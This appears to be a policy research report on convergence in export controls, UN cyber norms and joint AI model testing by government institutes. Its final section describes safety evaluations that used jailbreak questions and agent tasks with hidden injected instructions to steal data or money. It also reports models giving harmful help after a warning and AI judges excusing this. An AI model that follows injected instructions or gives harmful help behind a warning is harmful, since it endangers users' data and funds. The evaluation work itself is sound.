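Belgium counts as having the first two rules, although they apply in only part of the country. Germany and France, two of the EU's largest exporters, have none of the three. Stricter rules do not necessarily lead to stricter licensing. Bulgaria has all three rules, yet it granted licences for the exports to Azerbaijan that Human Rights Watch found. Its current provision on unlisted goods took effect only in May 2024, after those exports, but they already needed licences as listed items.

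The EU also runs a small exchange of practices to reduce such differences. A government that adds goods to its national list must notify the Commission and the other governments, and the Commission publishes the lists together. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that a government may then require licences for goods on another member state's list without first writing a list of its own. Goods move freely inside the EU, so if only the Netherlands controls a machine, a trader could send it to another member state and export it from there. The second state can close this gap by requiring a licence, but it does not have to.

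### Convergence in a smaller group

Whether the new controls count as convergence or fragmentation depends on which states are compared. Suppose, for illustration, that all 42 Wassenaar members start with a strictness score of 5 for quantum computers, and that the United States and the eleven countries in its framework move to 8. Policies among those twelve are again identical and now stricter, which is upward convergence. Across all 42, the average score rises from 5 to about 5.9 and the standard deviation from 0 to about 1.4, so average protection on paper improves while the members become less alike.

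The smaller group can still reduce the danger if its members make most of the goods. Very few companies can build the most advanced chip-making machines, so agreement among a handful of governments might be enough. When many countries produce a good, buyers can get it from outside the group. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight.

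*Multilateral export controls*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes the same choice among the older groups. The Australia Group, which Russia and China never joined, takes technical decisions more efficiently, but both countries can supply the goods it controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both and suffers from their disputes with the West. The institute recommends a coordination mechanism for like-minded suppliers alongside the existing groups. Keeping those groups would preserve a place to talk to Russia and China, but the new mechanism would make the wider lists less important. It would also strengthen the Chinese government's existing complaint that Western countries are turning the groups into a new COCOM.

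Commercial motives also make it harder to treat a stricter rule as a safer one. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, written for the US Congress, gives two reasons for the United States to coordinate with other countries: controls work better when buyers cannot get the technology elsewhere, and American exporters do not lose business to foreign competitors. The second reason would apply even if the controls did nothing for security. European governments have worried that joint controls could provoke China, damage their trade and favour American firms. Korzak finds that rivalry with China has driven recent American reforms, while human rights have mattered more in the EU's.

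A control that keeps spyware from a repressive government and one that slows a rival's chip industry can raise a strictness score by the same amount. To call either control safer, a researcher would have to name the danger and show that fewer of the goods reached the people who cause it. The evidence on whether this happens is poor and not encouraging. Investigators keep finding Western components in the weapons of countries the controls are meant to keep them from, although nobody knows how many more there would be if each supplier state had written its control list alone.

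## Cyber norms: from agreed text to national measures and state conduct

Experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the UN's eleven cyber norms in 2015. The norms describe responsible conduct in general terms, so officials cannot copy them into law as they can the exact entries on export control lists. Some of the norms concern operations that governments carry out in secret.

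### Protect, cooperate, refrain

The UN text gives each norm a letter. The table sorts them by what a state would have to do.

| Type | Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | e | Respect human rights and privacy online |
| | g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| | i | Keep the supply chain for digital products secure |
| | j | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies |
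| Cooperate | a | Work together to make digital technology more secure and stable |
| | b | Consider all relevant information after an incident |
| | d | Help each other act against criminal and terrorist use of technology |
| | h | Respond when a state under attack asks for help |
| Refrain | c | Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts |
| | f | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
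| | k | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks |

Critical infrastructure means systems the public depends on, such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies. Emergency response teams are specialists who handle attacks on a country's networks. The grouping is approximate, since norm c, for example, also requires a government to act against hackers on its own territory.

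A country that protects its own power grid benefits whatever its neighbours do, so free-riding should not stop governments from implementing most of the protective norms. Restraint is harder because an intelligence service or army has to give up a tool it may want. Game theory would therefore predict visible progress on protection and much less on restraint.

The wording of norm f also permits a lot. It covers only damage that is intentional and contrary to international law, and the 2015 report adds that the norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". Governments that disagree about what the law forbids can therefore disagree about whether an operation broke the norm. A state that breaks into a power company's network and waits has not yet damaged anything. The norm may be shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

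### Two working groups and a permanent forum

Only selected governments sat on the UN's early expert groups. In 2019 the UN opened a working group to all its members. It met in parallel with the last expert group, and both finished in 2021. A second working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements by states over the group's eleven sessions. The group adopted three progress reports and a final report by consensus. Its main practical results were a worldwide directory of contact points and a plan for a permanent forum.

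The members disagreed throughout about what to do next. Western governments wanted states to carry out the norms they had already accepted. Russia, Iran and Cuba argued that the UN was paying too much attention to implementation and should also write new, legally binding rules. The chair proposed a voluntary checklist of steps for carrying out the norms, but the members could not agree on it.

The permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, first met on 30 and 31 March 2026. *The UN’s New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the European technology policy institute interface, describes a five-year cycle, with plenary sessions and two informal working groups meeting in the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. One working group deals with specific security challenges and the other with helping states build the skills and institutions they need. The groups share a single week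 of meetings a year unless their organisers add more. The March meeting ended without an agreed agenda for the plenary because the old dispute over new rules had resurfaced.

None of these forums reviews its members as the OECD's Working Group on Bribery does, and states have been slow to report on themselves. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, runs a voluntary survey on how governments carry out the norms, but only Czechia has published its answers. Australia, Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published separate accounts of their measures. Russia has too, although it used a different list of norms.

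### Would the measures have come anyway?

Researchers can use process tracing to test whether a norm changed what a government does. They take one norm in one country and list the steps that should have occurred if the norm had an effect. The foreign ministry would pass the text to the ministry responsible, officials there would use it when drafting a law, parliament would fund the law, and inspectors or engineers would then do something new. The researchers look for evidence of each step, and do the same for rival explanations, such as a damaging cyberattack at home.

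Evidence is useful if it would be unlikely if the rival explanation were true. A memo written before the law, arguing that the country needs it to meet its UN commitment, would be strong evidence. A speech in New York listing the law as a contribution to the norms would be weak evidence, because diplomats would list it whatever had led to it. Dates can rule out an explanation, since a law drafted in 2013 cannot result from a 2015 text.

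The order of events matters because national practice can also shape the norms. Pawlak and Rupp (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, distinguish three ways in which national practice can match the norms. In adoption, a state copies the norm largely unchanged. In adaptation, it adjusts the norm to its own laws and institutions. In alignment, a state that helped write the norm already had the practice and brought it into the international text. Such states look compliant, but the UN has not changed their practice.

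### How the EU carries out the norms

Pawlak and Rupp studied the EU, which probably has one of the most developed sets of such measures in the world. They matched 55 activities from its laws, policies and institutions to the eleven norms. They counted an activity if its aims fitted those of a norm, whatever had caused it, and left out measures that member states had taken on their own. Their study shows which EU activities fit the norms, but process tracing would be needed to find out whether the norms led to them.

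Their evidence is strongest for norm g, on protecting critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 law requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water to manage their digital risks and report incidents. Governments must supervise them, write crisis plans and enforce the rules. Banks, airlines and electricity networks have further rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also reports on what organisations spend on security, so there is some information about enforcement as well as the rules themselves.

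For norm j, on software flaws, the change is more recent. ENISA found in 2022 that only four member states, Belgium, France, Lithuania and the Netherlands, had a national policy on reporting flaws in effect. NIS2 now requires every member state to adopt one and to name a team that passes reports between the person who finds a flaw and the company that has to fix it. ENISA opened a public database of known flaws in May 2025. Manufacturers will also have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

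The measures for norm f, on not damaging critical infrastructure, are much less substantial. Member states control their own national security, so the EU cannot forbid their armed forces to attack anything. Pawlak and Rupp list the EU's definitions of critical sectors, which might help military planners decide what to avoid. They also list a 2024 declaration on how international law applies in cyberspace, the EU's cyber defence policy, and a twice-yearly conference of cyber commanders. The conference is poor evidence of restraint, because commanders could just as well use it to discuss how to attack.

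Pawlak and Rupp are cautious about how much of this to credit to the UN. EU institutions rarely mention the norms when they make cybersecurity law, which could mean either that the norms have had a limited effect or that they have become so familiar that officials follow them without mentioning them.

Alignment looks more likely than adoption where work on a measure began before the UN norms were agreed in 2015. ENISA has run exercises that simulate attacks on critical infrastructure since 2010. In 2013 the European Commission proposed the predecessor of NIS2, and the Netherlands published guidelines on reporting software flaws. The UN text may still have helped officials to defend or extend these measures later, but nobody has traced that. Its influence is easiest to see in diplomatic documents such as the 2024 declaration, which refers directly to the UN framework.

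Pawlak and Rupp also see growing convergence between regions, because lists of recommended steps from Southeast Asia and the UN contain many of the same items as EU practice. Part of this overlap comes from their method, since they adapted some questions from the draft UN checklist. The lists also show what officials think governments should do, and practice may lag far behind. Where practice does converge, EU law may be the model. The EU pays for projects that help its eastern neighbours bring their rules into line with NIS2, and it advised Malaysia's cybersecurity agency while Malaysia was preparing a law it passed in 2024.

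### Confidence-building without inspections

States have also agreed on confidence-building measures for cyberspace, where incidents are easy to misread. A government that finds foreign code in its power grid may not know who put it there or why. The attacker may have imitated another country's methods, or the code may have spread further than its author intended.

Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, explains why nothing like the Vienna Document's inspections exists for cyber weapons. Inspectors can count tanks, but an attacker can copy malicious code in seconds and store it anywhere. Attackers often find weak systems with the same tools that defenders use to repair them. Inspectors would also need access to a country's most sensitive networks, where they might learn of weaknesses they could exploit. Some attackers leave little to inspect because they use legitimate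 software already on a victim's computers.

Cyber measures therefore depend on declarations, meetings and contact points, and a hostile state can take part in these as easily as a peaceful one.

The OSCE adopted 16 measures between 2013 and 2016, and the UN adopted eight between 2022 and 2024. Pleil used documents and interviews to rate how far states had carried out each one.

| Body | Measures | Widely implemented | Implemented, but not widely | Unclear or too little data |
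|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| UN | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

These ratings overstate how much the measures themselves led states to do, because Pleil counts activities that support a measure's aim even if governments undertook them for other reasons. She calls this implicit implementation. One OSCE measure, for example, encourages states to have laws that let their police cooperate against cybercrime. About 85 percent of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention, a treaty on that subject, but it came into force nine years before the OSCE measure. Another measure encourages national scales for rating how serious an incident is. Thirty-five of the 57 states have such a scale or are developing one, and in the EU this is largely because of EU law. Of the eight UN measures, only the contact directory has led states to take substantial action specifically to carry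 it out.

Some ratings also describe readiness rather than use. The OSCE has a procedure that lets a state request consultations when it suspects another of an attack. Germany and Switzerland led the drafting of its rules, and states practised it in 2024 and 2025. Pleil rates it as widely implemented, although no state has yet used it in a real case. Russia's refusal to explain its troop movements in 2022 gives reason to doubt that a suspected attacker would take part.

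An OSCE project to agree on common definitions was also only partly completed. Serbia led the creation of a glossary of more than 2,000 terms from national laws, but states have given up on agreeing what the terms mean because differences in their definitions reflect political disagreements.

Other regional bodies are at earlier stages. Southeast Asian countries and their partners mainly hold workshops. West African states adopted their measures in 2024 but had not put them into effect by the end of 2025.

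### Who answers the call

The contact networks offer clearer evidence of an effect, because a government has little reason to name an OSCE contact point without the OSCE. About 60 percent of OSCE states had named one by 2015. All but one now have, and Pleil credits years of work by OSCE staff, who arranged visits between contact points, ran training and began annual meetings in 2019. The staff also test the network twice a year. In the simplest test, contacts must confirm their details within 24 hours, and the response rate is good.

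States have used the network in real incidents too. Kazakhstan asked another government for information during an attack. Czechia warned others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany began to share more information on major incidents in May 2022 because of the tension after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The governments themselves reported these examples, and the OSCE does not track how often states use the directory. The examples show contact points passing on warnings, which is useful, but none shows two hostile states settling a dangerous misunderstanding.

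The UN's directory took much longer to set up. Government experts recommended national contact points in 2013, and the directory opened in May 2024. By then 92 states had named contacts, and by mid-2025 about 120 had, with roughly 300 people or offices listed. UN staff test the directory twice a year by sending a message that contacts must confirm within 48 hours. In 2024, between 60 and 70 percent of contacts confirmed in time.

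About 62 percent of the UN's 193 members had joined by mid-2025. If states answered at the 2024 rate, only about two in five UN members would be both listed and likely to reply within two days. This estimate is rough because the tests count contacts rather than states, and many states have several. The response rate may also have improved since 2024. A contact that takes two days to confirm a test message would be of limited help during an attack that spreads in hours.

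The directory tells a government whom to call, and the two sides then choose their own channel. The directory itself does not carry sensitive messages. Pleil notes that states have not fully agreed on what to use it for, and that some have already raised the possibility of misuse.

### Restraint and the record of attacks

Norms f and k are promises about conduct, so the best test of them is whether states attack each other's infrastructure. Governments have publicly blamed other states for many intrusions since 2015, and the table lists some of the best known.

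| Date | Target and effect | Accused state and accuser | Response of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian power companies; about 225,000 customers lost electricity for hours | Russia, by Ukraine and later the United States | Denied |
| May 2017 | WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers worldwide, including in English hospitals | North Korea, by the United States and Britain | Denied |
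| June 2017 | NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | Russia, by the United States, Britain and others | Denied |
| February 2022 | Satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries, as Russia invaded | Russia, by the EU, Britain and the United States | Russia denies such attacks |
| July 2022 | The Albanian government's online services | Iran, by Albania and the United States | Denied |
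| 2023–2024 | American energy, water, transport and communications networks; intruders gained access | China, by the United States and its allies | Denied; called it disinformation |

The Ukrainian blackout happened on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the blackout, NotPetya and other attacks.

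Not all of these cases clearly break norm f. The blackout fits the norm's wording well, if the accusation is right. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, so it is hard to show that the attackers meant to damage hospitals. Ukraine's armed forces used the satellite network, and the laws of war may allow an attack on military communications. The intruders in American networks apparently caused no damage, although American officials believe they were preparing to cause some in a future conflict. Norm f covers this last case least clearly, though it may be the most serious threat in the table.

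The list is also one-sided. Western governments publish accusations more often than others and seldom disclose their own operations. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied the report. Iran blamed Israel and the United States for a 2021 attack that disrupted petrol stations across the country. Pleil adds that many governments keep quiet about detected intrusions because they cannot prove who was responsible or do not want the political consequences.

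A list of attacks cannot show how many the norms prevented. Peacetime attacks that cut off power or water to many people seem to be rare, and the clearest cases hit Ukraine, where Russia had been fighting since 2014. States might be holding back because of the norms, but they might also find such attacks difficult, fear retaliation, or prefer to save their access for a war. The intrusions into American networks fit the last explanation better than the first, because a state that had ruled out such attacks would have little reason to prepare them.

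States accused of cyberattacks almost always deny the facts. They do not claim a right to attack power grids, and supporters of the norms can cite this as a sign that the norms have some influence. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1986 judgment on American operations against Nicaragua, finding that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions to that rule. But an accused state has other reasons to deny an attack, such as avoiding sanctions and protecting its methods. Russia also denied responsibility for the attacks on Estonian websites in 2007, eight years before the norms existed. In process tracing, evidence that would look the same without the norm has little weight.

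### The US–China understanding on commercial theft

One promise of restraint was made under threat. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. They also promised timely replies to each other's requests for information and help. The understanding did not cover ordinary spying on governments, which both countries wanted to continue.

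The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. In August, a few weeks before Xi was due to visit Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms. Xi could avoid them, at least for a time, by agreeing to the American proposal.

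Detected intrusions fell, but most of the fall came before the understanding, from about the middle of 2014. The security company FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese government. It counted more than 60 successful intrusions in the peak month, in early 2013, and fewer than ten in May 2016. The timing fits the American charges better than the agreed text. It also fits changes within China, where Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing military hackers under tighter control. Some groups may also have become harder to detect.

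The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, and the next month the United States charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' networks. By then the two countries were in a trade war. A threat of economic penalties has less force once they are in place, although China may have resumed the thefts for other reasons.

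Stealing trade secrets is close to a free-riding problem, in which a penalty can change a state's choice. China's conduct therefore gives some support to the view that threats produce restraint, and less to the view that China's promise itself did. The UN norms rely only on promises, as no government had to accept them under threat of sanctions.

### Norms as a ground for blame

Defenders of the norms reply that a norm, like a criminal law, can still be useful when states break it. With an agreed text, a victim can say that the attacker broke a commitment its own diplomats accepted, instead of only objecting to what happened. Other governments can then join the complaint without first debating what the standard should be.

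EU practice gives this some support. In 2017 the EU adopted procedures for responding jointly to cyberattacks, and it has since issued statements on attacks against Georgia, Ukraine, Britain and Australia, among others. According to Pawlak and Rupp, many of these statements refer explicitly to the UN framework. In 2020 the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, on six people and three organisations, over WannaCry, NotPetya and other operations.

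But the countries in these examples are the EU's partners, and the EU would probably have supported them anyway. The NotPetya sanctions did not prevent the attack on satellite modems two years later. An accused state can also defend itself with the 2015 UN report, which says that governments should substantiate their accusations. Russia and China often complain that Western governments do not publish enough proof, but publishing more could show the attacker how the victim identified it.

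Researchers would get better evidence by comparing similar attacks in which the victim did and did not appeal to the norms. If the norms help, citing them should lead more governments to join the accusation, including some not allied with the victim, and should bring faster or heavier penalties. Support would be most convincing from a government friendly to the accused state. To show an effect on conduct, researchers would have to find that the accused state then avoided similar targets for longer than states that escaped blame.

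Records from inside an attacking government would be even stronger evidence. If a legal adviser's note rejected a hospital or power station as a target because of the 2015 text, it would be hard to explain unless the text had influenced the decision. If such notes exist, they are secret and may remain so for decades.

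## Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Several governments can run the same test on the same AI model and compare results, though none can inspect another's stock of cyber weapons. In November 2024, government bodies that test advanced AI met in San Francisco as the AI network. Its ten members have published three joint exercises, the best evidence of what this exchange has changed.

Two institutes can test the same language model and get different scores without either making a mistake. Testers decide how to phrase each question, how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may use, and how high to set the temperature, which controls how random its output is. They may also run a compressed copy of the model. A program then usually searches the output for the answer, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Until institutes know how much these choices affect scores,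 one government cannot tell whether another's reassuring score means the model is safe or the test was easy.

### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages do not answer, to test whether the model invents an answer. The scores below, out of 100, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The standard deviations are calculated from those scores.

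| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after checking | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

The mathematics scores initially differed by more than six points. The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together, and found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points and the results converged, although the model had not changed.

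The reading scores differed because Singapore and Britain gave the model basic instructions, while the American institute told it to reason step by step and spent longer improving the instructions. The American score was more than nine points above Britain's. None of the three was wrong, because an ordinary user may give simple instructions while a determined one tries many. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help criminals needs something close to the determined user's result. After discussing the trade-offs, the institutes concluded that a range of scores describes a model better than a single figure.

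The institutes chose easy, well-known benchmarks because they wanted to test the procedure, not the model. The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the test's instructions were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

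Members presented their next exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore led this part of the exercise with Japan and ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and the members' own speakers of each language then marked the same answers.

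Human raters judged about 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and about 74 percent of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, though all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest and those for intellectual property the strongest. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

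The judge was less reliable than the headline scores suggest. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. These disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning and then harmful help anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Human markers did not always apply the same standard either. Canada's team marked the Cantonese answers according to Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired there in 2016, so a question meant to tempt the model into breaking copyright was harmless. Institutes could agree on every technical setting and still mark such an answer differently because their laws define the harm differently.

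The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate cybersecurity part, led by the United Kingdom. This part tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a benchmark from France. Members agreed on the instructions beforehand and read the records with Inspect, a British testing tool. This saved them much of the work they had done to reconcile results after the November exercise.

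### Counting passes and disagreements

By July 2025 members had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a payment service. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results on 17 July, alongside a meeting of the network in Vancouver. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. Every member except the United States took part.

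Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as making a fake identity. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but risky, such as sending private information to someone who shares a name with another contact.

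An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it. It passed a task with a hidden instruction by ignoring or refusing that instruction, but failed if it also refused the harmless request. It passed a risky task by completing it safely or asking for clarification. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

The pass rate is the share of all tasks that human markers scored as a pass. The discrepancy rate is the number of tasks on which an AI judge and the human markers disagree about pass or fail, divided by the number the humans could score.

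Suppose the human markers pass 60 of 156 tasks, fail 90 and cannot score six, perhaps because a tool broke. The pass rate is 60/156, or 38 percent. If the judge disagrees on 33 of the 150 scored tasks, the discrepancy rate is 33/150, or 22 percent.

The direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. If the judge marks as passed 30 tasks that the humans marked as failed, and makes the opposite error on three, it passes 87 of the 150 tasks, or 58 percent, while the humans passed 40 percent. An institute relying on that judge would think the agent much safer than the humans did. If the 33 errors were split almost evenly, the two totals would nearly match, although the judge would still be wrong on more than a fifth of the tasks.

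### Results by language

Across four of the languages, Model A, the larger agent, passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks overall, averaging 46 percent. Model B, the smaller one, passed between 14 and 35 percent, averaging 23 percent.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

English was safest for Model A but not for Model B, and no language was consistently safest across task types. Differences of a few points mean little, since two percent is about three tasks and the exercise used one run per language. The French team reported an English score of 60 percent for Model A while the Canadian team reported 57, perhaps because the teams treated unscorable tasks differently.

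A higher pass rate sometimes reflected an agent's incompetence rather than its safety. Model B's pass rate on tests for leaks of sensitive information was about eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to weak Farsi, since the agent often failed to operate the tools it needed to follow a harmful instruction. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. Incompetence could also lower the pass rate, because agents failed harmless tasks they could not finish. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

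According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with humans on an average of about 23 and 28 percent of tasks. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages they were more lenient than humans, for example treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Both were stricter than humans in Mandarin, so an institute could not correct for leniency by making the same adjustment in every language.

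### Test settings in cybersecurity

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two other downloadable models, E and F, on Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode. In both benchmarks, an agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text. The main measurements used ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

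| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts | From 5 to 10 | Little further gain in certainty |
| Tools | Removed Python or the command line | Slightly lower scores; agents found ways round the loss |
| Instructions | Asked for more reasoning | No significant effect |

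The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, the models solved more than half of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of those in Cybench. Temperature was the only other setting with a significant effect, and only for Model E. Model F's other settings already limited how random its choices could be, so the same temperature was not comparable across the two models. The report's key findings attribute the decline in performance to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. But the detailed results all show the decline in Model E, so someone probably swapped the labels.

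Faults in the test also affected the scores. A search for error messages suggested that the computer environment caused problems in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Four of ten attempts at one task failed because the instructions told agents to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". In tests of hacking ability, such mistakes make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

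These results are useful mainly as advice to testers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies now sell.

### Who ran the models

Members can learn different things from the same exercise, depending on what they do in it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the July 2025 exercise. The table counts the exercises in which each member had a recorded role, led some part or ran models.

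| Member | Recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models being tested. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada translated and marked the Cantonese and Farsi tests. Since Canada is rich, lack of money cannot fully explain why neither country has documented runs, and either government may have chosen to specialise. The report on the November 2024 exercise names only its three leaders, and later reports may describe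 leaders' work in more detail than other institutes' work, so an institute may have done work that the reports omit.

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part does not by itself enable an institute to test models independently. They accept that their definition of independence partly builds in this result, because it includes being able to run and repeat a test. The point still matters for how practices spread, because an institute that only marks answers learns where models fail in its language but may not learn how to set up the test or find a fault in the software. Kenya's markers were well placed to notice the judges' errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the judges. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not a member.

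By October 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise. Members had by then moved on to writing guidance.

### Agreement on principles

In December 2025, the month the network dropped "safety" from its name, members met researchers and companies in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out the results in February 2026. Members agreed that testers should:

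- decide what they want to find out before they begin;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- match the settings to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday use;
- check results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately and make the main findings easy to understand;
- give the uncertainty in their results and consider different languages and cultures.

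Few testers would object to the points above, but members did not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, which tests to put first when money is short, or whether every test needs a theory of how the ability could cause harm. They also had not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone. Similarly, in the environmental policies that Holzinger and colleagues studied, governments agreed that a rule should exist sooner than they agreed on its exact content.

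The guidance became more specific in July 2026, when members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives best practices for outside testers, such as companies that test models for governments or businesses. It covers tests that software scores without a human checking every answer.

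Some of its advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. Members advise testers to mark all answers the same way, but to let the instructions vary if the aim is to find a model's best performance. This is a sensible response to the different reading scores of November 2024. They also advise testers to compare AI judges with human markers on a sample of answers, and to try a small run before the full test.

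Another recommendation is to split the questions into three groups. Testers use a handful to explore how the model behaves, most of the rest to improve their instructions, and about 20 to 30 percent for the final measurement. Without this split, they could tailor the instructions to the questions used for that measurement and overstate what the model can do in general.

The document builds mainly on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. It also draws on the British institute's method for finding a model's best performance and Singapore's starter kit for testing AI applications. For the American institute, this is closer to what Pawlak and Rupp call alignment than to learning, since other members endorsed much of what it was already writing. NIST said in February 2026 that the institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". But a government can promote its own methods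 because it thinks they are good, and the borrowing from Britain and Singapore suggests that the other members did more than endorse an American draft.

The document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or how to interpret results. Members had already tested safeguards together in February 2025 and agents in July 2025, but their agreed advice covers the simpler kind of test they began with. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will concentrate on agents. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have each published their own answer to one of the open questions. Members can discuss these answers but have not yet agreed on a common position.

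### Borrowed tools and changed methods

The clearest sign that members learned from each other is that they changed their methods between exercises. In response to problems in the February 2025 exercise, they used two AI judges in July instead of one, and hid the judges' verdicts from the human markers because markers had said that seeing them could influence their decisions.

Members also used each other's software. Britain's Inspect became the common tool for the cybersecurity work, and British statistical software helped separate the effects of the different settings. In July 2025 the testers used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written, although that institute did not take part. The British and American institutes have also published joint advice on analysing test records.

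This is better evidence than a list of agreed principles because it concerns what testers did. But it comes from shared projects, in which a leader can choose the software for everyone. It would be stronger evidence if an institute kept the borrowed tool or setting when it tested models alone, which reports on joint work cannot show. Singapore's national tests, for example, might show whether it kept the corrections from November 2024.

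Members have not settled on one tool. Singapore ran its parts of the exercises on its own platform, Moonshot, and Britain used Inspect for its parts. The best-practice document recommends either. This departs slightly from what theory predicts for a pure coordination problem, but it does little harm if both tools produce comparable results. Members have compared the tools' results only once, on one model, with benchmarks that were too easy for it.

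### A shared measure without a shared limit

The institutes' ways of measuring have begun to converge. The institutes found out why their scores differed, removed some of the causes and recorded part of what they had learned. Convergence is strongest among the institutes that ran models and weakest in tests of agents, where even the human markers disagreed about what counts as safe.

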